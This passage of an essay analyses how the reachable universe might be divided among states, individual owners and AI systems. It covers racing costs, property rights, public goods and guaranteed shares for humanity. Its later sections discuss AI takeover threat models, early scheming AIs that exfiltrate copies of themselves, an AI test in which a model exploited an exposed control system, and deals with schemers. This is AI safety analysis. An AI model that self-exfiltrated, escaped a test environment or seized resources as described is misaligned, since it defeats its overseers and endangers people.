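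A bet on the race, unlike a bet on a cake, also gives both sides a reason to try to change the outcome. Critch and Russell mention two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, which neither of them can change. But North and South can both affect who wins the race, and a treaty that gives the winner 94% leaves them with nearly as much reason to hurry as no treaty would.

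### Would a race waste much?

People who want an early division often fear a race for the galaxies as much as a war over them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star when nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so each star goes to whoever lands first. In this model, as long as the settlers at the front are multiplying, some of them can give up part of that growth to travel faster, and their descendants pull ahead. This continues until everyone at the front gives up so much growth for speed that, on average, only one of the craft leaving each star survives to settle another.

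Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Dividing resources early would be one way to coordinate. But the case for doing so depends on how much waste it would prevent, and Hanson's 1998 model doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the race would consume. The model even allows for large regions full of unused resources behind the front.

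Sandberg calculates that high speed need not take many resources. The mass of a single solar system, converted into energy, could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of the 10²² stars within reach, at about 96% of the speed of light. Getting much closer to the speed of light takes far more energy, but dust and radiation limit how fast any craft can safely go. Selection would also have few generations to work on, because Sandberg's probes can fly straight to distant galaxies instead of making many short hops like Hanson's settlers.

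Settlers who want something other than territory need not fall behind, either. They can fly as fast as everyone else and carry instructions to wait until no galaxies are left to claim before building what they value. If those instructions slowed a craft by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after a journey of 10 billion years.

But speed is only one thing that racers can buy. Once both sides are flying as fast as physics allows, as Sandberg notes, extra probes work like lottery tickets. Suppose that North and South are competing for a galaxy worth V. North spends x, South spends y, and North's chance of getting it is x/(x + y). North's expected profit is

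V · x/(x + y) − x,

which is highest when V · y/(x + y)² = 1. If both powers reason this way, each spends V/4. Together they burn half the value of the galaxy, and each still has only a 50% chance of getting it.

This result holds only if the racers can use that much matter in time. Most of the matter they could burn lies in galaxies they have yet to reach, and by the time they arrive and turn it into more probes, the front may be far away. A race could therefore waste a negligible amount of the universe or a large part of it, and no one has a convincing estimate. The risk of war is a better reason for an early agreement.

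The race supports the premise that nobody knows who will win, because even the side with more resources can make mistakes. Sandberg expects that side to win everything in an open race between mature civilisations, by making its probes faster. But in one of his examples, a party with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe directly to a target 200 light years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A weaker rival would need 361 years for the same flight, but if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can launch a faster probe and get there after 214 years. The weaker side can also launch early and in secret, which is another risk for the favourite to insure against.

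### Competing for a place at the table

Competition for space resources could start before interstellar travel is possible. Forethought worries that a country with a temporary lead could seize the resources of the solar system and never lose its advantage. Its example is Russia, a modest state in the mid-1500s that had better military technology than the peoples around it and was about 50 times larger by 1900. Forethought hopes that firm international agreements, made far enough in advance, would replace an all-out race with a process that most parties support. Countries would then gain more by cooperating than by trying to dominate.

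Talking about the division could also start the scramble sooner. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the owner of a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, would control the future because no economy on Earth could compete. A country that understood this would shift its effort from growing its economy on Earth to generating power in space. An international conference on who gets which galaxies would alert every government that attended to the advantage of owning a swarm.

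The outcome probably depends on when the shares become final. If a treaty gives North half the sky on the day it signs, and everyone expects the treaty to hold, North gains no galaxies by building more launchers afterwards. If instead the powers only announce that they will divide the sky in 30 years, in proportion to launch capacity, each has 30 years to build otherwise unneeded launchers to increase its share. The formula for the contested galaxy applies here too, with North's share of the sky in place of its chance of winning. Each power would be willing to spend up to a quarter of what the whole sky is worth to it, which is far more than it has. Dividing the sky by population would be worse if parties could copy their members.

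Even if shares become final at signing, a government that expects talks and thinks the shares will follow bargaining power has a reason to gain more of it first, perhaps by speeding up its AI programme. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, but a known end date would give everyone a deadline to prepare for. Governments would prepare less if they signed while galaxies still seemed irrelevant to them. But Drexler's argument works only on leaders who expect enormous growth, and they would have the most reason to prepare.

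## Property rights over galaxies

North and South are governments, and a treaty between them would not settle which of their citizens gets what. Other writers propose giving stars and galaxies to individual people, who would own them much as they own houses or company shares today. The idea came from an argument about investment.

### From company shares to galaxies

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell asked what would happen to inequality if machines could do every job. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on the essay, lists what their argument assumes: AI and robots replace all human labour, capital keeps earning high returns, governments redistribute little, humans still own most of the capital, and everyone respects private property however large the holdings get. Under these assumptions, inequality would grow without limit, and the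 investors who plan furthest ahead would eventually own galaxies.

Differences in saving are enough to produce this. Suppose two people start with the same fortune and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests all the earnings and the other spends half of them. After a century the first is 105 times richer than the second. Today wages limit such gaps somewhat, because a person without capital can work and save, but in the future Patel and Trammell describe, nobody would pay for human work.

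People in Silicon Valley began to joke, and some to worry, that they had only a few years left to escape a "permanent underclass". The blogger Scott Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026). He thinks a future in which a few oligarchs own everything is unlikely, and that most people would be fine even if it happened. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

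This is a joke, but at 4.4 million stars per dollar, a tenth of a single billion-dollar fortune would come to 55,000 stars for every person alive. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* does a similar calculation with ordinary money. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for everyone on Earth, which would take eight years at one doubling every six months. Both calculations assume that the rich choose to give. They also assume that property rights survive superintelligence, which *On Owning Galaxies* disputes.

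The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations from appropriating outer space, but lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers private owners. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, until recently the ban was usually read as covering them too, because private property needs a state to guarantee it.

### The rules in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, contains a fuller version of the proposal. The forecasters who wrote it call it a recommendation, not a prediction. They describe the division of space in an epilogue and in a supplement, the Space Governance Plan. Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they kept this material out of the main text because they feared a discussion of galaxy auctions would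 put off officials in Washington.

Everybody receives a claim worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the affectable universe, or two galaxies. Owners may sell their claims for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period that the supplement calls somewhat paternalistic. A tenth of the resources goes to people who have behaved altruistically. All owners must respect some universal rights, including freedom from slavery and torture. Other options in the supplement are releasing resources in instalments and putting AI enforcers on every probe.

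The altruists' tenth of the 20 billion galaxies would be 2 billion. If a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 galaxies, almost 900 times what each person would get from an equal split of the rest. People would therefore have a strong incentive to appear altruistic to whoever was judging. One critic of the epilogue thinks the scheme would be unusually easy to game. The critic also doubts that it would change behaviour much, because people who fear permanent inequality will probably try to get rich instead of being good and hoping for a prize.

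The universal rights are hard to define. According to the supplement, even a superintelligence might need to think for a while about exactly what counts as torture or slavery. One question in the supplement is whether a painful experience is acceptable if a very good life would be impossible without it.

In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, readers of the scenario also argued about owners with rigid beliefs. One did not want to give large parts of the universe to fanatics, religious or secular, and thought bans on slavery and torture were nowhere near enough. Another replied that the alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values would win, and that "live and let live" had worked better than most other ways of settling religious conflict. This reader also thought settlers were unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. A third, Wei Dai, pointed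 out that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their own devotion.

If Dai is right, a child born in such a galaxy may need a right to leave, which one of the readers suggested adding. But leaving requires somewhere to go, and every other galaxy would have an owner too. People born after the division would own only what somebody gave or sold them.

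Individual titles have one advantage over a treaty between states. Another critic feared that if China received a share of space in proportion to its population, a dictator could gain power over up to 10⁵² future people. Giving the claims to citizens instead would reduce this danger, provided that the government couldn't take them back.

*AI 2040* doesn't insist on the details. According to its reply to readers, the specific rules are meant to show what an answer might look like, and sufficiently wise AI systems should work out most of these questions.

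### An equal split and a split by wealth

If 8 billion people shared Ord's 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get 2.5 galaxies, or about 250 billion stars. If humanity never left the Milky Way, each would get 12.5 stars.

*If the stars were given out today* instead divides the stars in proportion to present wealth, using figures from the bank UBS. The table gives the average for each group, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

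| Wealth | Who is in the group | Galaxies per person | Stars per person, Milky Way only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% of people | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6 | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 | 400 |
| $1 billion to $50 billion | 2,638 people | 190,000 | 930,000 |
| Over $50 billion | 26 people | 4.9 million | 25 million |

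Anyone whose wealth is below the world average of about $56,000 would do better under an equal split. If shares were proportional to wealth, people in the poorest group would each get about one eightieth of an equal share, which is still 3 billion stars. Even if only the Milky Way were divided, six of them would share a star, and a sixth of the output of a star like the Sun is trillions of times humanity's current energy use.

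The gap would probably be wider in practice. These figures describe the early 2020s, and if Patel and Trammell are right, wealth will become much more concentrated before anyone can claim a galaxy.

### Would the rich live longer?

The critic who doubted the reward for altruists argues that inequality would matter even to someone who owned 3 billion stars. In the critic's view, people find it hard to feel sorry for such an owner because they are thinking of luxuries, like a second mansion, that add little to a life. But a mind needs energy to keep running, so a person with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. The critic objects that under a permanent split by wealth, the one-galaxy owner would die a thousand times sooner because of who happened to be rich in the decade when advanced AI arrived.

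A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a mind needed the same power, an owner who could turn all the stars of one galaxy into energy could live for 3 × 10⁴⁹ years, and an owner of 1,000 galaxies could live for 3 × 10⁵² years. If every year is worth as much as the first, the second life is a thousand times better. If each doubling of a lifespan is worth the same, the first life contains 164 doublings of a single year and the second contains 174, which is 6% more.

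People may well disagree about which of these is right. Someone enjoying life in its 10⁴⁹th year will presumably not want to die, and will not be consoled by having had most of the available doublings. But few people today would give up much to have the second lifespan instead of the first.

Distance reduces the advantage somewhat. Anything sent home from a galaxy has to cross the same expanding space as the craft that went there. A round trip at the speed of light can therefore reach only half as far as a one-way trip, or 8.25 billion light years, which covers an eighth of the volume. An owner who stayed on Earth and held 1,000 galaxies scattered across the affectable universe could bring energy back from only about 125 of them. Copies of the owner could live in the others, but it is unclear whether their years would count as the owner's own. A rich owner could also avoid the problem by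 buying galaxies close together.

The critic also compares the future with rich countries today, where people no longer die in famines but still die from homelessness or lack of medicine. Galaxy owners could likewise die for lack of necessities if these become more expensive as others grow richer. But if the resources needed to run a mind depend only on physics, an owner of one galaxy would be safe for an extremely long time.

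Political power is a more immediate concern. Another commentator argued that inequality beyond a certain point keeps growing, because the rich can pay for laws that take more from the poor, and that only a reasonably equal society can prevent this. The risk would be greatest early on, while everyone still lived in one solar system under the same few governments. Someone who owned a galaxy 5 billion light years away would still need those governments to honour the title.

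### Should owners be allowed to sell?

Even an equal division could turn into a division by wealth, because the epilogue's rules let people sell their claims for money. The critic can point to Russia, where from 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many ordinary Russians sold theirs for little money, and within a decade a small number of people controlled much of the economy.

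The right to sell was only part of the cause, however. In 1995 and 1996, some of the largest oil and metals companies passed to a few bankers through a separate scheme called loans for shares. Banks lent the government money against shares in these companies and took control of the shares when it didn't repay. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped this. Any warning here for galaxy owners is about what a government does with the resources it has not yet handed out.

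Many Russians sold their vouchers because they needed cash in a collapsing economy. Galaxy owners in *AI 2040* would not have that need, because every person's yearly dividend from AI rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But Russians also had little idea what their vouchers were worth, and galaxy owners would know even less about the value of what they owned. They could not visit their property, and most would have to wait billions of years for anyone to reach it.

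A galaxy might not sell for much. One estimate from early 2026 puts the average price at the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in shares today. The upper figure is the world's assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. The lower figure is 1% of that, based on a guess that if all the galaxies together sold for less, some later government would probably call the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

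At $250 a galaxy, an equal share would sell for $625 and the whole affectable universe for $5 trillion, about a third of what the billionaires in the table own. If most people thought of a galaxy as a curiosity and took the $625, a few buyers could own nearly everything. A reader of *AI 2040* doubted that such a takeover could happen, because there wouldn't be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The reader would be right if everyone held out for $1 million, since all the world's present assets would then buy out only 6% of people.

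The critic would rule this out by making the shares inalienable, so that owners could use them but not sell them, pledge them as security for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. The law already treats some property this way. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. Such rules usually protect something that people will need later and might give up too easily now, which would include a galaxy if its owner's lifespan depends on it.

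But a ban on sale would also block trades that make both sides better off. Many people would be happy with a good life on Earth and have no use for 2.5 galaxies, while others have linear values and would pay a lot for more. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people with diminishing returns will trade away most of their resources to people with linear values. Under a ban, people with linear values couldn't buy galaxies from people who don't want them. The ban would also prevent swaps between people who want near galaxies and people who want far ones, like the one that made both powers 50% better off in the earlier example.

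The critic doubts that much would go to waste, since an owner with no other plans could have the galaxy mined and the output sent to Earth. By the calculation above, this is impossible for seven galaxies out of eight. Even for the others, the owner would have to hire someone to do the mining. If the contractor kept 99% of the output as a fee, the contract would effectively be a sale, so a court would have to decide how large a fee was legal.

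A narrower ban could avoid some of these drawbacks. If people could exchange galaxies for other galaxies but not for money, they could still swap near ones for far ones. Or the law could make only part of each share inalienable, say a tenth, so that everyone would keep at least 25 billion stars and could sell the rest. The waiting period in *AI 2040* is even less restrictive. It would give people time to learn what they own, but it would not protect anyone who sold after it ended.

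### A million owners and one common project

Property rights could also lead to a poor outcome even when all the owners are equal, nobody sells and nobody steals. Forethought illustrates this with a million people who each own one distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which only that owner cares about, or with something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. The second use is a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it.

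Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. A galaxy full of simulations is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to anyone else, while a galaxy devoted to the common project is worth 0.001 to each of the million people. Each person gets 1 if everyone builds simulations, but 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 if everyone contributes to the project. They would therefore all prefer that everyone contribute.

But each owner decides only about one galaxy:

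| The owner's choice | If nobody else contributes | If everybody else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Build simulations | 1 | 1,000.999 |
| Contribute | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The owner gains 0.999 by building simulations instead of contributing, whatever the others do. Every owner reasons this way, so nobody contributes, and each gets 1 instead of 1,000.

If people value the common project at a fraction m of what they value their own, an agreement among N equal owners is worthwhile when N × m is greater than 1. If m is one thousandth, there must be more than 1,000 owners. Forethought thinks that fractions of one in a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and one in a few billion somewhat plausible. This is an argument for spreading ownership widely, because a single owner of everything would spend it all on simulations.

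Unequal ownership doesn't necessarily prevent an agreement. An owner with a fraction s of all the galaxies gets s from using them privately and m if everyone contributes everything, so the deal is attractive if s is smaller than m. Elon Musk had $432 billion at the end of 2024, just under a thousandth of the world's wealth. If m is one thousandth and galaxies are distributed in proportion to that wealth, even Musk would gain. If m is one millionth, everyone with more than $450 million would refuse. If inequality grew without limit, as in Patel and Trammell's argument, most galaxies would eventually belong to people with no reason to agree.

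Each owner could sign a contract promising to contribute on condition that everybody else does, but a single refusal would cancel the deal. If each of the million owners has a 99.999% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is about 1 in 22,000.

The contract could instead take effect once 90% have signed. An owner's signature would then matter only if it brought the total to 90%. Suppose an owner thinks that anywhere between 80% and 100% of the others will sign. The chance that this owner's signature is the deciding one is about 1 in 200,000, and the reward if it is would be about 900, so the expected gain from signing is 0.0045. But there is about a 50% chance that the contract succeeds anyway, in which case an owner who signs gives up a galaxy worth 1 and gains nothing by it. The owner therefore does better not to sign. Forethought modelled such contracts and found that they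 usually fail in populations of thousands to tens of millions, unless the gains are extremely large.

More elaborate contracts have similar problems. The organiser could promise signers a small bonus if the contract failed, but owners would still be tempted to let others pay if it succeeded. Owners might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the project, because then nobody would expect them to contribute. The organiser could respond by charging everyone who had ever cared about it, but would have to commit to this before the owners altered their minds.

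Owners who treat their own choice as evidence about what similar people will choose may have a reason to contribute. If such an owner believes that more than 1,000 of the million owners, themselves included, will all decide the same way, contributing looks better than building simulations. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to count such evidence, and an owner who considers only what their choice causes will still keep the galaxy.

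Forethought therefore favours taxes, which is how governments pay for most public goods now. In the example, every owner would vote for a tax of 100%, because each would lose 1 and gain 1,000. Someone would have to collect the tax from galaxies millions of light years apart, and Forethought suggests that AI enforcers might do this. If owners gave up everything in tax, their property rights would mainly determine who gets a vote.

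The result depends on what people want. If everyone ends up with exactly the same values, they will all fund the same things without any agreement. If they have no values in common, there is no joint project to fund. Agreement also makes no difference if people always spend a fixed fraction of their resources on moral causes. Many people seem to behave like this today, since they rarely give more when they learn that a charity does much more good per dollar than they thought.

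Wide ownership can even reduce what goes to the common project. Suppose each person has a private use for only one galaxy. A single owner of the affectable universe would keep one galaxy and give the other 20 billion or so to the project. If 8 billion people shared ownership, they would keep 8 billion galaxies and leave only about 12 billion for the project. This happens when people care so little about the project that they would keep their first galaxy even if everyone else promised to match their contribution.

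People might also agree on the wrong project. If someone values the good of their own nation 100 times as much as the good of the world, a deal with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to them as one with all 10 billion people on Earth. Others might pool their galaxies to punish wrongdoers far more than they deserve, which would be worse than a million galaxies full of simulations.

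## A guaranteed fraction for humanity

Rules about who may own, sell or tax a galaxy matter only if the strongest party respects them, and that party may one day be an AI system. A more modest proposal is a guaranteed fraction, a minimum share that humanity keeps however weak it becomes, while everything else could go to whoever is strongest.

People use "a guaranteed fraction for humanity" to mean three things. A subsistence floor would keep everyone alive and provided for. A territory would leave humanity a place, such as Earth or the solar system. A percentage would give humanity a share of everything anyone ever reaches. The table compares them, assuming 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, all as bright as the Sun.

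| Guarantee | Amount | Fraction of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for 8 billion human bodies | 800 billion watts | 10⁻³⁶ |
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| The solar system | One star | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.01% of everything | 2 million galaxies | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% of everything | 200 million galaxies | 10⁻² |

For the first three, an AI would mainly lose time. An AI that expanded as fast as it could would probably build its first factories on Earth, and their heat and waste could kill everyone. To keep people alive, it would have to build more slowly or somewhere else. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses the delay would be less than a month and thinks it very likely would be less than a year. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, so a month loses a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion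 stars, which is roughly one part in 80 billion of everything. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth itself would still mean losing less than a billionth of everything. Keeping people only as uploads, simulations of their brains on a computer, might mean losing a trillionth.

Reserving the whole solar system could mean a greater loss, because the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light years, as *On Eating the Sun* points out. An AI that had to reach the next star before building anything large would lose more than four years, or about 13 galaxies. But it might only need to use some sunlight temporarily. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes take six hours of the Sun's output to launch, and leaving Earth its usual light during that time would lengthen the launch by about 10 microseconds.

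### Why a tiny fraction might be enough

Meeting most human wants would take only a small share of the universe's resources. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that 5% of the world's income could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings. They argue that it might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gives something.

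Shulman and Bostrom apply this to digital minds that get far more wellbeing out of resources than humans do. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to such minds, and a split that gives the minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving the minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think an ordinary person may find it at least 90% as good as giving humans everything. Under the split, each of 8 billion people would get 25 million stars.

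The 90% figure depends on how quickly returns diminish. If people valued resources at the square root of their amount, 0.01% of everything would be worth only 1% as much as all of it. If each doubling of resources adds the same value, humanity could double its present energy use about 116 times before it used the light of every star, and 0.01% of that light would allow 102 of those doublings, or 88% of the value. The figure is therefore roughly right for people whose returns diminish as fast as the logarithm, but far too high for people who want many galaxies.

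Another argument for giving people more than a floor is fairness. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill everyone, she shares the risk, so she should get a matching share of the benefits if it goes well.

### The billionaire and the sunlight

Sparing humanity would take few resources, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that this alone would not lead a superintelligence to do it without a treaty. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight to leave a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford to, and would do so only if he wanted something that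 the $77 would pay for.

Humanity might try to buy the sunlight. Comparative advantage, a standard result in economics, seems to imply that it could, because two parties can both gain from trade even when one is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If each country makes 30 of each for itself, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes all the buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hotdogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

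But the result assumes that Sylvania's workers survive and keep their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many were slaughtered. An AI would trade sunlight for human work only if people could use that light to produce more of what it wants than it could produce itself. Nate Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a sufficiently capable AI could take its trading partners apart and build better ones from their atoms.

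Yudkowsky's argument also depends on some AI wanting all the sunlight. He bases this on how companies train their systems. In a security test, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. Developers reward this kind of persistence because easygoing systems don't solve hard problems. If an AI settled in the woods with one small solar panel, its makers would call it a failure and build a different one. Yudkowsky also expects that if an AI has a hundred different goals, at least one of them will always benefit from a little more energy.

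If an AI cared about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 8 billion people use about 800 billion watts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. So whether humanity gets even the smallest guarantee depends on what the AI wants.

### How much concern would be enough?

Arnault may be a poor example for Yudkowsky's argument. Readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* pointed out that he has given about $100 million to charity, which is over a million times $77. However, he chose the causes himself, so his donations don't show that he would give $77 to anyone who asked. Another reader objected that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, and that people grant this more easily than a gift.

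Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in a reply to Soares that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences could easily be as messy as people's, and that even a very weak wish for humans to live would outweigh such a small gain.

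Soares answers that making an AI care slightly about people is nearly as hard as making it share human values. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but it might then replace humans with an improved version. People who protect nature might likewise redesign it so that animals no longer suffer, and the original animals might not recognise the result.

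How much concern is enough depends on how the AI values everything else. A reader of Greenblatt's essay imagined an AI that values a star at 1,000 if it uses the star itself, at 10 if humans use it, and each human death at −1. For this AI, killing 8 billion people would be as bad as losing 8 million stars. The reader concluded that it would delay its expansion to keep people alive but give them nothing more. But if a month's delay loses 25 billion stars, the AI would wait only 14 minutes. An AI with linear values would wait a month only if it cared more about human survival than about a quarter of a galaxy.

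An AI with diminishing returns to resources needs much less concern for people in order to spare them. If it values each doubling of its resources equally, a month's delay loses it the equivalent of about one 55-billionth of a doubling. Almost any wish for people to survive would outweigh that loss.

In the reader's example, the AI loses 990 for every star it hands over, so it would never give humanity a percentage. An AI's slight concern for humans is an argument for a subsistence floor and perhaps for humanity keeping Earth. Life at that floor might still be unpleasant. Soares fears that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman replied that assigning several AI guards to every person would cost little compared with the person's food. That would protect the AI, but people would live under guard.

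Greenblatt lists three cases in which people would die even though an AI cared slightly about them. The AI might be so impatient that a month matters a great deal to it. It might never get round to such a minor goal. Or several AIs might be racing, and whichever one slowed down to protect people would fall behind. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days adds almost nothing to the total resources but could give one side a much larger share of them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* warns that if AI systems keep building new ones, those that are better at seizing resources will become more common, whatever their predecessors cared about.

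Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have slight concern for people at about 85%, whether naturally or because somebody gives it something in return. He puts the chance that this concern would not be enough at 20%, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and is enough. He expects an AI takeover to kill about half of all people, with a 25% chance of extinction, and this includes people who die during the takeover or because an AI actively wants them dead. The reader with the example about stars gave at most a 15% chance that an AI would care even a little, and both sets of figures are guesses about AIs that nobody has built.

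Yudkowsky has to assume that the AI's concern for actual people is almost exactly zero, and that nobody else gives it a reason to spare them. Christiano and Greenblatt have to assume that the AI cares about the people who exist and not some substitute, that it values the last quarter of a galaxy less than their survival, and that no rival forces it to hurry. Some stray concern for humans seems more likely than all three of these conditions holding, so humanity has good reason to look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the AI's kindness.

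### Paying an AI to spare people

Christiano suggests that people who keep control of their own AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. If it put the chance at one in a million, the promise of 0.0013% of the universe would make up for a month's delay, even if it valued resources linearly.

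The people who pay would have to exist somewhere, perhaps in another quantum branch of the universe where things went better. The reader who doubted Greenblatt thinks such branches would be too rare to offer much. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human brains as data and sell them to aliens who wanted to keep them in something like a zoo, which few people would accept as their guaranteed fraction.

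Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, takes this idea further. The "cosmic host" is any distant civilisations, simulators or gods whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They may share norms, and a superintelligence could work out what these are and see an advantage in following them. It would then be a good cosmic citizen, using a permitted portion of its resources for its own purposes and respecting the interests of others.

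Bostrom doesn't claim to know what the norms are. They might give every civilisation equal influence, allocate influence by energy, or give most of it to the powerful. The last rule would not help humans who had lost control. Humanity might also have to give something up, because the norms would apply to its own galaxies too. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the whole idea rests on weakly supported assumptions about what AIs and aliens want and whether such different minds would come to think alike.

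### Promises in both directions

Humanity could also bargain directly with AI systems while it is still the stronger side. People would promise AI systems a share of the future if humans stay in control, and the systems would promise humans a share if humans lose control. Like North and South, the two sides would have to agree before either has won.

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose part of this exchange in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). An early schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers but has little chance of taking over. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an imaginary one that is caught smuggling a copy of itself off the company's servers. *Making deals with early schemers* points out that such an AI should expect a more capable model to replace it soon, so it has few good alternatives.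 Developers could pay it to admit that its goals differ from theirs and to help them control later systems. Buck (2025) writes in *Linkpost*, a summary of the proposal, that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse.

The share of the universe an AI would need to be promised depends on how it values resources. Suppose an early schemer has a 1% chance of taking over everything. If it values resources linearly, it needs a promise of at least 1% of the universe, or 200 million galaxies. If it values resources at their square root, 0.01% is enough. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* concluded that it would be a great waste not to offer deals that require so little.

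Those shares are enough only if the AI is certain it will receive them. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that people will keep their word, the linear AI needs a promise of 10% of everything, and the square-root AI needs 1%, which is a hundred times its earlier share. If it puts the chance below 1%, even a promise of the whole universe is worth less to it than trying to take over.

An AI might also turn down a fair offer because it expects a later model with the same goals to take over. But if it wants things for itself, such as its own survival, the success of a similar model wouldn't help it.

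### Why would an AI believe a human promise?

An AI has unusual trouble checking what people tell it because, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains, humans control much of what it sees and remembers. A developer could offer the same deal to a thousand copies to find out which ones accept, and then delete the copies. A promise would be more believable from a company with a record of telling its models the truth, even when a lie would have been useful.

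Most legal systems also don't let an AI sue anyone. Some proposals would let AIs enforce contracts themselves, which supporters hope would make peace more attractive to them. Others would put money into a trust whose human trustees must act in the AI's interest. The scheme in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) depends less on how courts would treat such unfamiliar cases and more on particular people keeping their word. An AI's choice between these schemes should depend on whether it has more reason to trust judges or the people who made the offer.

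None of this helps much with galaxies, because no court or trustee today can deliver one. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can complete soon and the AI can check, instead of long-term promises. One such deal might give the AI computing time this month for a project of its choice. A promise of 2 million galaxies meets neither condition. The parties could still combine a small transfer now, to show good faith, with a large one later.

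Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later. This solves one practical problem, since a deleted AI can't collect its share. It also lets developers restrict a system for safety now without giving up on treating it fairly.

People would have some reason to give the AI its galaxies, because they would lose very little by doing so. But Yudkowsky rejects this argument when the AI is the one giving galaxies to people. If the AI wanted to fill its galaxies with something that people found worthless or disgusting, many would object to giving it even one, however many they had left.

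The AI's commitment is even less reliable than humanity's. An early scheming AI can confess and do honest work, but it can't guarantee what a superintelligence built three years later will do. The system that has to honour humanity's share probably won't be the one that agreed to it. The size of the share it would honour depends on how much it could gain by taking everything.

To deal with this, Shulman and Bostrom propose that people create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect human rights and privileges, and that build their successors to want the same. They compare the arrangement with protecting the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family, which are all expensive to support. But they worry about engineering minds to consent. Many people would object if parents edited their children's genes to make them respect existing institutions, even if the children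 later said they were glad. The plan also requires people to know how to give AI systems lasting values, and knowing that would already remove much of the danger.

### Who counts as human?

A guarantee for humans needs a rule about who is human, and the party applying the rule may be the one that owes the resources. A superintelligence that owed humanity 2 million galaxies could fill them with simple, cheerful creatures that met the legal definition of a human.

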